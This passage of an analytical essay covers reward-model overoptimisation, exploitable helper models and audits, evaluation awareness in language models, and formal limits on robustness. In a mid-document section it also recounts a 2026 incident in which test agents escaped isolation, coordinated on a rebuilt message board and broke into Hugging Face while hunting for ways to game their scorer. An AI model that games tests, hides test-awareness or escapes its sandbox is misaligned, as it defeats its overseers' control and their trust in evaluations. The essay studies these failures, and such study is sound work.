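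Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score s is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. Among answers with proxy score s, the average true score is

s × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of every extra point is real and half is noise. The true score is lower than the proxy score, but it never falls as the proxy score rises. For it to fall, the proxy must make another kind of error. Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall they saw was that the proxy had learned rules that hold for ordinary answers but fail for extreme ones. It may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers are long enough. Selection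 therefore makes scores overstate the outcomes, but it makes the outcomes worse only if it reaches options where the proxy makes this second kind of error.

One result counts against a simple version of the argument. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion, and the true scores of both peaked at almost the same distance. But Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes. They thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy, and warned that the pattern might not hold for models that can.

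Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters gave the true scores, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers wanted to know how much search a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

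√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is a limit on how far the search may move the model from its starting point, measured in the same way as d². Once K exceeds about log M, more search brings no further gain and risks a loss. The dependence on M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the experiments, though for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

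Under this formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. A developer who makes the search a thousand times more intense can't easily make up for it with better data. Aouad and colleagues selected from answers that a model had already written and used another model's preferences in place of people's, so the figures may differ for a language model trained against human feedback.

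*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the reasoning to much more capable systems. It considers objectives that reward an agent for outcomes, however the agent brings them about. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with such an objective causes a catastrophe, although an agent that acted at random would be harmless. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary score of its camera images would rearrange the world to raise the score, which would probably go badly for people. To prevent this through the objective alone, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also gives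 good results, much as the true score in the experiments was highest at a moderate amount of search.

The proof depends on an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed score. Some researchers point to human behaviour to argue that a useful system doesn't have to work like this. Marklund and colleagues therefore show how dangerous intense search could be, but not whether future systems will search that intensely.

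### Helper models

Reward models are one example of a helper, a model that developers use to train or check a more important one. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI argues that most plans for aligning advanced AI depend on helpers, and that the main system will exploit the helpers' weaknesses if it has the ability and the incentive. The essay rates several plans on both. Here are four of them:

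| Role of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model that scores the main system in training | Medium | High | High |
| AI overseer that helps people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Model that the main system learns to imitate people with | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Tool that audits the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

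The essay calls these ratings subjective. They depend mostly on whether the helper's verdict feeds back into training. When it does, training partly rewards fooling the helper, and the "adversary" may just be the routine that adjusts the main system's parameters. Imitation is safer because training rewards only a close match to the examples.

An audit puts less pressure on the helper, but developers can add pressure without meaning to. Suppose a faulty model has a 5% chance of passing an audit. A developer will probably not discard an expensive model after one failure. If the developer adjusts the model and tries again, for up to 20 audits in total, and each version is still faulty with the same 5% chance of passing, the chance that one of them passes is about 64%. The developer's retries select for a version that passes, even if the model has no information about audits.

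Helpers may still have exploitable errors even when they are very capable. FAR.AI's main evidence for this comes from the board game Go. Its researchers trained an opponent to play against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. KataGo looks ahead before each move, and searching 2,048 positions is enough to make it strongly superhuman. A later opponent won 76% of its games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions.

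KataGo shows that a system can perform excellently on average and still make errors that a search finds easily. It is less clear how far this result applies to helpers. The researchers trained their opponent specifically to beat KataGo, which is more like training against a reward model than like a single audit. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also says that general systems at human level may turn out to be robust. FAR.AI would rather develop alignment methods that still work when the helpers have weaknesses, which is similar to Raff and colleagues' advice to rely less on the model.

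### Models that recognise a test

Audits can also mislead developers if a model behaves differently when it is under test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Removing the signs of a test while keeping the task the same is a perturbation. Every model undergoes this perturbation when it is deployed, so a safety property that fails under it is worth very little.

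Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real and never in tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see violations in 0.5% of cases, a tenth of the true rate. Developers who select models by their test results will favour this model over one that breaks the rule 1% of the time everywhere, although the second breaks it a fifth as often in real use.

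Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of such recognition in six openly available models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They recorded how each model's internal activity differed between phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", then used that difference to tell prompts from a test of honesty apart from ordinary conversations. Given one prompt of each kind, the method ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time at each model's best layer, compared with 50% by chance. The honesty questions also differ from ordinary chat in topic and style, so the results may partly reflect those differences.

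The models rarely mentioned a test. Another model read 3,000 answers from each and found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of them. What the models wrote also correlated only weakly with the internal signal (below 0.19). A developer who searches a model's answers for remarks about tests could therefore miss most cases in which it recognises one. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, however, the models did write more about being evaluated.

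Heidari and colleagues measured what models represent and what they write. They did not measure whether the models break more rules when they see no sign of a test, and the safety question depends on this. Some evaluators already treat the problem as serious. The researchers cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was in a test.

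Evaluation awareness can arise without a plan to deceive. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) compares scheming, the covert pursuit of hidden goals, with sycophancy, giving people what they seem to want. In experiments on GPT-OSS-20b, strengthening internal features associated with sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening those associated with scheming. A sycophantic model may simply be good at detecting what testers expect. Its test results could still mislead them, which fits the reply that selection doesn't require malice.

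### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI wanted to find out what its models could do, so it ran them without many of the safeguards in its public products. It relied instead on isolating the agents from the internet and from one another, but both forms of isolation failed.

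*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs much of what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is in public use.

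The agents were searching for a passing score (the first premise), and many could not get one honestly. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. When the agents could not pass in the intended way, they kept looking for other ways.

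Most of the agents had already found a way to produce the hidden text by cheating, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they had got it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the software made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results. A reviewer who had examined the real scoring software for loopholes would not have predicted the attack, because the agents were optimising for a score they had imagined.

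The isolation also had flaws that OpenAI's earlier testing had missed. The agents got out by combining several weaknesses that nobody had known about, which random behaviour would almost never do. They could also recover from a setback. In early July, OpenAI wiped a message board that agents had built in May, while repairing the service that hosted it and without realising what the board was for. By 8 July the agents had a new one.

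So far the case supports the argument from selection, but researchers who think such a system was built wrongly can also cite it. OpenAI calls the agents' behaviour misaligned. It found that attempts at complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced them. The mistake therefore came before the escape, but OpenAI understood this only afterwards, so the isolation had to contain a model whose faults its developers did not fully know.

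The case gives less support to the expectation that agents will avoid situations that would mislead them. A few did, including one that read the board and wrote in its reasoning that this was "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought the research would be useful and because they tended to help other agents.

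One incident is not enough to estimate how often agents in other settings would do the same. The outside investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the enormous transcripts, and they found mistakes in its work.

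OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency could drop more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The test conditions here seem to have made the model's behaviour much worse, whereas evaluators usually worry that a model will behave better in a test than in use. Developers therefore can't assume that test results err in a particular direction.

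A hundredfold drop may still not be enough when agents can share what they find. It would have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and one of them could have posted a working method for the others.

OpenAI has since tried to reduce both the search and the errors it can find. It is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible, and using graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. It has also tightened the isolation and now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. The new graders could reduce the incentive to cheat, but they are also helpers whose verdicts feed back into training, the arrangement FAR.AI considered most open to exploitation.

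## Whether one notion of robustness can capture what safety requires

People use the word "robust" for a car that resists a printed patch, a classifier that still works in a foggy port, a radiation machine that tolerates a typing correction, and a score that holds up under intense search. A single notion that covered all of these would save engineers a lot of work. But somebody who says that such a notion exists may be making any of three claims:

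- One definition fits every use of the word.
- One measurement predicts how a system will do on every kind of robustness test.
- A system that is robust enough is safe.

Each claim could be true or false regardless of the others. Speed has one definition, distance over time, but someone who runs fast may not swim fast, and being fast at either doesn't make someone a safe driver.

### A common definition

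Freiesleben and Grote consider three possible reasons why researchers use "robustness" in so many ways. Researchers may have different purposes, the word may cover phenomena with nothing in common, or robustness may be another name for something better understood, such as accuracy on new data from the same source. They accept only the first reason. Their main evidence is that the same four concepts (target, modifier, domain and tolerance) can describe very different cases.

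In their example, a model diagnoses COVID-19 from chest X-rays. An engineer can ask whether the model's accuracy stays stable when a hospital buys a new scanner, whether one patient's diagnosis stays the same when a single feature of the image changes, or whether the software's explanation of a diagnosis stays the same after retraining. The target is the accuracy in the first case, the diagnosis in the second and the explanation in the third. The modifier only has to come before the target in the process of building and using the model, because otherwise changing it could not affect the target.

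Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, offer a more mathematical definition for classifiers. They start with a rule Q that gives the probability of each altered version x′ of an input x. The robustness of a classifier f at x is the probability that its answer stays the same:

ρ(x) = Q( f(x′) = f(x) | x )

An overall score then adds this up over all inputs:

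R = ∫ H(ρ(x)) G(x) dx

G sets the weight of each input, for instance by how often it occurs, and H sets how much partial stability counts. Suppose three equally common images have ρ = 1, 0.99 and 0.98, where ρ is the share of alterations that leave the answer unchanged. If H(ρ) = ρ, the score is the average, 0.99. If H is 1 when ρ = 1 and 0 otherwise, only the first image counts and the score is one-third. The average is suitable when the alterations are random noise, but the strict score is better when there is an attacker, who would find the 1% or 2% of alterations that change the answer.

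Writing definitions in a common form can settle disputes. Tibo and colleagues point out that some researchers found that robustness conflicts with accuracy, while others found a conflict only for altered images unlike any natural ones. They attribute such differences mostly to what each group meant by robustness, which would be clear if each group wrote down its Q.

The two frameworks seem to disagree about a detector that answers "no pedestrian" to everything. Tibo and colleagues postulate that it is maximally robust, because they want to keep robustness separate from accuracy. Under Freiesleben and Grote's definition, the verdict depends on whether the target is the detector's answers, which never change, or its accuracy, which is 99% where one frame in 100 contains a pedestrian and 90% where one in ten does. Their definition can express both verdicts, which supports their claim that it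 covers the whole field.

A shared definition still doesn't specify the perturbation set. In their experiments, Tibo and colleagues obtained Q in two ways. For small attacks, they specified it by hand as a ball around each image. For larger changes such as blur and rotation, they say that nobody knows Q in advance, so they used examples of corrupted images. One standard classifier was 98.4% accurate on clean handwritten digits but averaged 69.7% over 15 kinds of corruption. Accuracy rose as their method received more corrupted examples to learn from. This gain came from the examples, and the definition would have applied equally well to a collection that left out the corruption that matters most.

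One definition of robustness can probably cover every use of the word. But a safety engineer who has that definition must still decide which perturbations a safety property must withstand, just as someone who knows the definition of speed must still decide what the speed limit should be.

### Trade-offs between kinds of perturbation

Robustness to one kind of change often fails to carry over to another, as the tests on natural and artificial shifts showed. Sometimes robustness to one kind even reduces robustness to the other. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that this trade-off is unavoidable for one simple task.

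With some numbers filled in, the task is to classify examples as +1 or −1 using 10,001 features. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other 10,000 features is weak, averaging 0.02 for class +1 and −0.02 for class −1, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, but the sum of all 10,000 averages 200 or −200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct about 98% of the time.

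One attacker may change every feature by up to 0.04, so the allowed changes form an L∞ ball. Another may change any features as long as the absolute values of the changes add up to at most 2, which is a limit on their *L1 norm*.

| | Accuracy using the strong feature | Accuracy using the sum of the weak features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 95% | 98% |
| Up to 0.04 on every feature | 95% | 2% |
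| A total change of 2 | 0% | 98% |

The small change to every feature can move the sum by up to 400 but can't reverse the strong feature. The total change of 2 is just enough to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but hardly affects the sum.

Combining all the features would not let a classifier withstand both attacks. One attack lowers every weak feature of a class +1 example by 0.04. The weak features then look like those of class −1, while the strong feature is still +1 in 95% of cases. The other attack reverses the strong feature of a class −1 example. The weak features still look like those of class −1, and the strong feature is now +1 in 95% of cases. The two altered examples have exactly the same distribution but different correct answers, so any accuracy a classifier gains on one it loses on the other. Its average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than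 always giving the same answer.

Tramèr and Boneh prove nearly the same result for small changes to every feature combined with small rotations and shifts of an image. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions, and a classifier that can no longer locate it has to rely on the weak features.

They caution that this task is much simpler than real data. To see whether something similar happens in practice, they trained classifiers on handwritten digits and small colour photographs against several kinds of attack at once. These usually misclassified an additional 5% to 10% of images compared with classifiers trained against one kind. The worst case was a digit classifier trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, which was only 52% accurate. Its accuracy had looked higher under the usual attacks, which follow the classifier's gradients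 (which show how each pixel affects the error), because training had made these gradients useless for finding L1 and L2 attacks. Attacks that didn't use gradients revealed the lower accuracy.

Trade-offs also appear between ordinary disturbances. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) sorts image corruptions by spatial frequency. Random noise contains a lot of high frequencies, which are rapid changes from one pixel to the next. Fog and loss of contrast mostly affect low frequencies, which are gradual changes across the picture. Training on images with added random noise made classifiers more robust to high-frequency corruptions and less robust to low-frequency ones. Training a car's detector this way to handle grainy pictures at night might make it worse in fog.

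*Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports that the same researchers also trained classifiers on random low-frequency changes. This did not make them more robust at low frequencies and made them worse in fog, and the researchers saw no clear trade-off for low-frequency corruptions. However, the Fourier study found that AutoAugment, which trains on a mixture of image alterations, gave relatively good robustness at low to middle frequencies.

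The accuracy lost by combining several kinds of robustness may also depend on the method. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) trained classifiers differently and compared them with Tramèr and Boneh's. It noted that Tramèr and Boneh didn't mention restarting their attacks from several random points, so their classifiers' true accuracy could be lower than reported. Better training could therefore reduce their figure of 5% to 10%, and stronger attacks could increase it.

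Even a method that removed the trade-off completely would need a list of the perturbations to train against, and it would not let a tester infer one kind of robustness from another. Tibo and colleagues leave open how far a good score on one measure guarantees a minimum score on another. There is no such guarantee for the two attacks in the table, because the classifier that uses the strong feature never changes its answer under one attack and can always be made to change it under the other.

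Attackers can also combine perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh found that a little noise combined with a small rotation fooled classifiers more often than the full amount of either alone. A system can therefore pass a separate test for each perturbation and still fail when two occur together.

### Highly optimized tolerance

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, physicist Jean Carlson and control engineer John Doyle give a more general reason to expect such trade-offs. They model a forest as a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each empty or holding one tree. A spark lands on a square, and if there is a tree, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it. The planner wants as many trees as possible to survive an average spark. A dense forest planted at random forms one huge connected patch and burns down. A planner who knows where sparks usually land can plant densely and leave lines of empty squares as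 firebreaks, mostly where sparks are common. In the simulations, more than 90% of the squares still had trees after an average spark.

Such a forest copes very well with the fires the planner expected, but it has new weaknesses. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire through. If sparks start to land evenly across the forest, large fires become more common than small ones, because sparks are more likely to land in large patches.

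A smaller example shows the size of the effect. A forest has 1,100 trees, and 99% of sparks land in one half of it. The planner has enough firebreaks to make eleven patches:

| Layout | Average loss, sparks as expected | Average loss, sparks land evenly | Largest fire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eleven patches of 100 trees | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ten patches of 55 in the risky half, one of 550 in the other | 60 | 303 | 550 |
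| Nine patches of 61 in the risky half, two of 275 in the other | 63 | 168 | 275 |

The second layout has the lowest average loss under the expected sparks, but when the sparks change, it loses three times as many trees as equal patches would.

Carlson and Doyle note that designers can reduce this fragility by giving up some yield to gain robustness to further uncertainties. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) add risk aversion to the model and find that disastrously large fires become much rarer. In the example, a planner who thinks doubling a fire's size makes it four times as bad would choose the third layout, which loses only three more trees on average than the second and halves the size of the largest fire. Both planners had to anticipate fire, though, and no layout would stop a beetle that can fly over the firebreaks.

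Carlson and Doyle say that their forest model isn't meant to represent any real system, but they see the same pattern in engineering. A computer network can lose a router without much trouble but is extremely sensitive to software bugs. Excellent performance under the disturbances that engineers planned for is therefore weak evidence of how a system will handle others, and optimisation may have achieved that performance by making the system more vulnerable to them.

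### A limit on robustness at every input

The third claim, that enough robustness makes a system safe, assumes that a system can be robust enough. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Levin Hornischer (2026), a philosopher at LMU Munich, proves that almost no useful system can meet one natural demand for robustness. The demand is that whenever a model behaves in a certain way, such as answering "this is a 2", it does so robustly. One might think a model must at least meet this demand before we can trust that behaviour.

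Suppose this means that if the behaviour occurs at an input, it must also occur at every input less than ε away. Suppose also that any realistic image can be turned into any other in steps smaller than ε, without passing through an unrealistic one. Then the behaviour occurs either for every realistic image or for none.

The proof follows a path from an input where the behaviour occurs to any other input. Each input on the path is less than ε from the one before it, so if the behaviour occurs at one, it also occurs at the next. The behaviour therefore occurs at every input on the path, including the last.

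For example, suppose the braking car computes a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that someone is in the road, and brakes whenever the score is above 0.5. Let ε be 0.1. The car brakes at 0.55 but not at 0.46, so its braking isn't robust in this sense. Changing the threshold doesn't help. If a robust car brakes at 1, it must also brake at 0.95, then at 0.9, and, after 20 steps of 0.05, at 0. Only a car that always brakes or never brakes meets the requirement.

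Hornischer's main theorem needs neither a distance nor connected inputs. It uses four principles that seem reasonable on their own:

- *Factivity*: if a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows the behaviour.
- *Robustness*: wherever a trustworthy behaviour occurs, it occurs robustly.
- *Countermodels*: if a trustworthy behaviour is absent at some input, there is an input where it is robustly absent. A model that reliably recognises a 7, for instance, should robustly not see one in a clear 2.
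- *Moore-closure*: if a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the fact that no slight change can trick the model into it. More exactly, if φ is trustworthy, so is ψ = "φ occurs, or φ is robustly absent". (The name comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences such as "it is raining, but I don't know it".)

Together they imply that every trustworthy behaviour is trivial. If the behaviour occurs at any one of the inputs similar to a given input, it occurs at all of them, so no boundary separates inputs with the behaviour from inputs without it.

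To see why, suppose a trustworthy behaviour φ has a boundary. Then at some input φ is absent but a slight change would produce it, so ψ is false there. By Moore-closure ψ is trustworthy, so by Countermodels ψ is robustly false at some input s. This means φ is robustly absent at s. But by Factivity ψ is also false at s, which means φ is not robustly absent there. This is a contradiction, so φ has no boundary. The argument adapts a lemma about knowledge that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963, which shows that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known.

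### Weaker versions of robustness

Hornischer compares three ways to make "robustly" precise. In the *uniform* version, the same ε applies to all inputs. In the *non-uniform* version, each input needs some margin, however small. In the *probabilistic* version, a behaviour is robust at an input if its probability of occurring exceeds a given threshold when the input changes at random, with small changes more likely than large ones. The last column shows what each version implies for the car that brakes above 0.5. The probabilistic entry assumes that the score shifts by up to 0.1, with every shift equally likely, and that the threshold is 70%.

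| Version | What it gives up | Where braking is robust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform, ε = 0.1 | Any behaviour with a boundary | From 0.6 up |
| Non-uniform | Countermodels | Everywhere above 0.5 |
| Probabilistic | Factivity in its full form, and Countermodels in Hornischer's example | Above 0.54 |

The non-uniform version makes braking robust wherever it occurs, since a margin of 0.01 is enough at 0.51 and a margin of 0.0001 is enough at 0.5001. Countermodels fails because 0.5 is the only input at which a slight change can trick the car into braking, and no input has that weakness throughout its surroundings. But this version requires very little. Hornischer shows that a typical neural network that says "stop sign" when its confidence exceeds 90% satisfies it automatically, however badly it was trained. A stop sign with a few stickers can fool the network without violating this version,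 because the network still has some tiny margin within which its answer doesn't change.

Hornischer regards the probabilistic version as a promising middle way. His example has two states, which one can picture as a clear photograph and a blurred one. A random change leaves the clear photograph clear with probability ¾ and turns the blurred one into the clear one with probability ½. A detector finds the pedestrian only in the clear photograph, and the required probability is ⅔. Detection is then robust wherever it occurs without being trivial. Countermodels fails, because a failure to detect is not likely enough to be robust in either photograph.

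For safety, the loss of Factivity is the bigger problem. A system can pass the probabilistic test despite a single disastrous input surrounded by harmless ones, and it even counts as "robustly" safe at the input where it does harm. Random noise will rarely hit that input, but an attacker can choose it. Two behaviours may also each be robust when their combination is not. If the required threshold is 70%, a car that brakes in 80% of nearby cases and steers correctly in 80% passes on each, but it may do both in only 60%.

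Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, keep the non-uniform idea but change what counts as nearby. They object that ordinary distance between images makes too many models count as robust. Instead, a person first decides which examples the classifier must get right under small changes. That person might include clear stop signs but leave out parking signs and signs in extremely poor weather. They then use the smallest system of neighbourhoods that contains the chosen groups.

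In one example, a classifier labels five images as an 8, and a person marks the three clear ones, which then count as robustly classified, while the two untidy ones don't. The account also allows conclusions about the clear cases alone, such as that every robust 8 has two closed circles. But the three images count as robust because the person marked them. Pichler and Tagliaferri suggest training a classifier with extra labels for clear examples, so that it learns a smaller core region inside each class. They report no experiment, and engineers would still have to test whether the trained classifier is stable in that core. The person who marks the images also decides which cases are relevant, and a car maker may need to include road signs in poor weather.

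### Named regions and abstention

Hornischer's theorem doesn't apply to a requirement that covers only a named region. Suppose the car must brake at scores of 0.7 and above, drive on at 0.3 and below, and do both despite any change in score smaller than 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the car meets this requirement. The chain can step from 0.7 to 0.62, where the car must still brake, but it ends there because the requirement doesn't require braking at 0.62 to be robust.

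The limit applies again if the regions are too close together. If the car had to brake at scores of 0.55 and above and drive on at 0.45 and below, with the same margin, it would have to do both at 0.5. The engineers would then have to accept a smaller margin, leave some of the difficult cases out of the requirement, or improve the sensors so that fewer scores fall in the middle. Naming regions also has the drawback that somebody who only sees the car brake can't tell whether the score was 0.9 or 0.51, and so whether that decision was robust. Hornischer wanted a behaviour that people could trust whenever they saw it.

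Another way to avoid this problem is to let the system abstain near the boundary. Suppose the car brakes above 0.55, drives on below 0.45, and slows to walking pace in between. If each response had to be robust wherever it occurred, the theorem would still apply, and the car would have two boundaries instead of one. But engineers can require only that no change smaller than 0.1 switches the car between braking and driving on. The car meets this requirement because the middle band is 0.1 wide. The chain argument fails in the band because the requirement allows small changes to switch the car into or out of walking pace.

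How well abstention works depends on what the car does when a score falls in the band. Slowing down has its own risks, as the example of stopping in fog showed, and a larger margin needs a wider band. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a margin of 0.1 would make the car slow down in at least a tenth of cases.

Triviality isn't a problem for some properties. "The car doesn't hit a pedestrian" should be true everywhere. In Hornischer's terms, a safety property that holds throughout the operating domain is trivial there, which is what engineers want. Braking, however, has to happen at some inputs and not at others, so a proof that it happens everywhere or nowhere is a problem. The theorem limits the robustness of a classifier's answers much more than the robustness of a safety property, which can hold despite many changes in those answers.

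### From robustness to safety

A stable output can be dangerous, as with the detector that always answers "no pedestrian". Freiesleben and Grote mention a less obvious case. Some methods try to explain an image model by highlighting the parts of the picture it relied on, and researchers found that certain methods produced stable highlights even when the model changed. This robustness is a flaw, since an explanation ought to depend on the model it explains.

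Tibo and colleagues prove what else is needed to get from stability to accuracy. If a classifier has accuracy α, perturbations change the correct answer with probability at most ε, and they change the classifier's answer with probability δ, then its accuracy under perturbation is at least

α − ε − δ

With values of 95%, 1% and 3%, the bound is 91%, which is far from enough to ensure safety. If one frame in 100 contains a pedestrian, a detector can miss every pedestrian and still be 99% accurate.

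The claim becomes more plausible if the safety property itself must stay stable. If the property holds under enough perturbations, the system is safe from the harm that the property describes. Since the property already specifies the harm, the remaining question is whether engineers could choose the perturbations by a rule that ignores harm, such as one based on their size, likelihood, or ease of generation.

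A rule that includes every perturbation works in principle, but no car could pass the test, since the perturbations would include falling trees and replacing the braking software with a computer game. Freiesleben and Grote reject universal domains for a similar reason.

A more modest rule is to include everything that can physically happen. This can work for a small, closed system. The model of the Therac-25 has only 64 possible extra transitions, so a program can take all of them into account without anyone first deciding which are dangerous. But the analysts had already chosen to model the keyboard, the beam and the turntable, and to leave out the colour of the casing, because they knew how the machine had hurt people. Nobody could list everything that can physically happen to a car on a public road.

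Any other rule leaves out some change that can happen. A car could keep its safety property under every change in the test and hit someone under the omitted one, so passing the test doesn't imply that the car is safe. An engineer can still defend the omission by arguing that the resulting harm would be rare or mild enough to accept, or that preventing it is someone else's job. These arguments depend on what the harm is. Likelihood alone can't justify the omission, because the acceptable rate depends on how severe the harm is, as in the screening of fog.

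Real systems aren't built to fail at the one condition testers forgot, so a broad test that ignores harm can be good evidence in practice. Artificial snow, for example, predicted fairly well which driving programs would cope best with real snow. But testers have to check this for each kind of change, because artificial fog was a poor predictor. The evidence also gets weaker when designers optimise for the test. Likewise, if a forest is planned to withstand one pattern of sparks, its success against that pattern is weak evidence that it would withstand another.

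Enlarging the set of perturbations can make a system less safe, because robustness to some perturbations can worsen performance under conditions that matter more. In the forest example, a planner who prepares for evenly spread sparks that never come loses 100 trees in an average fire instead of 60. If a car maker trains a detector against perturbations that could never hurt anyone, and this adds even a few percentage points of error in fog, the car will hit more people even though the detector does better on the larger test.
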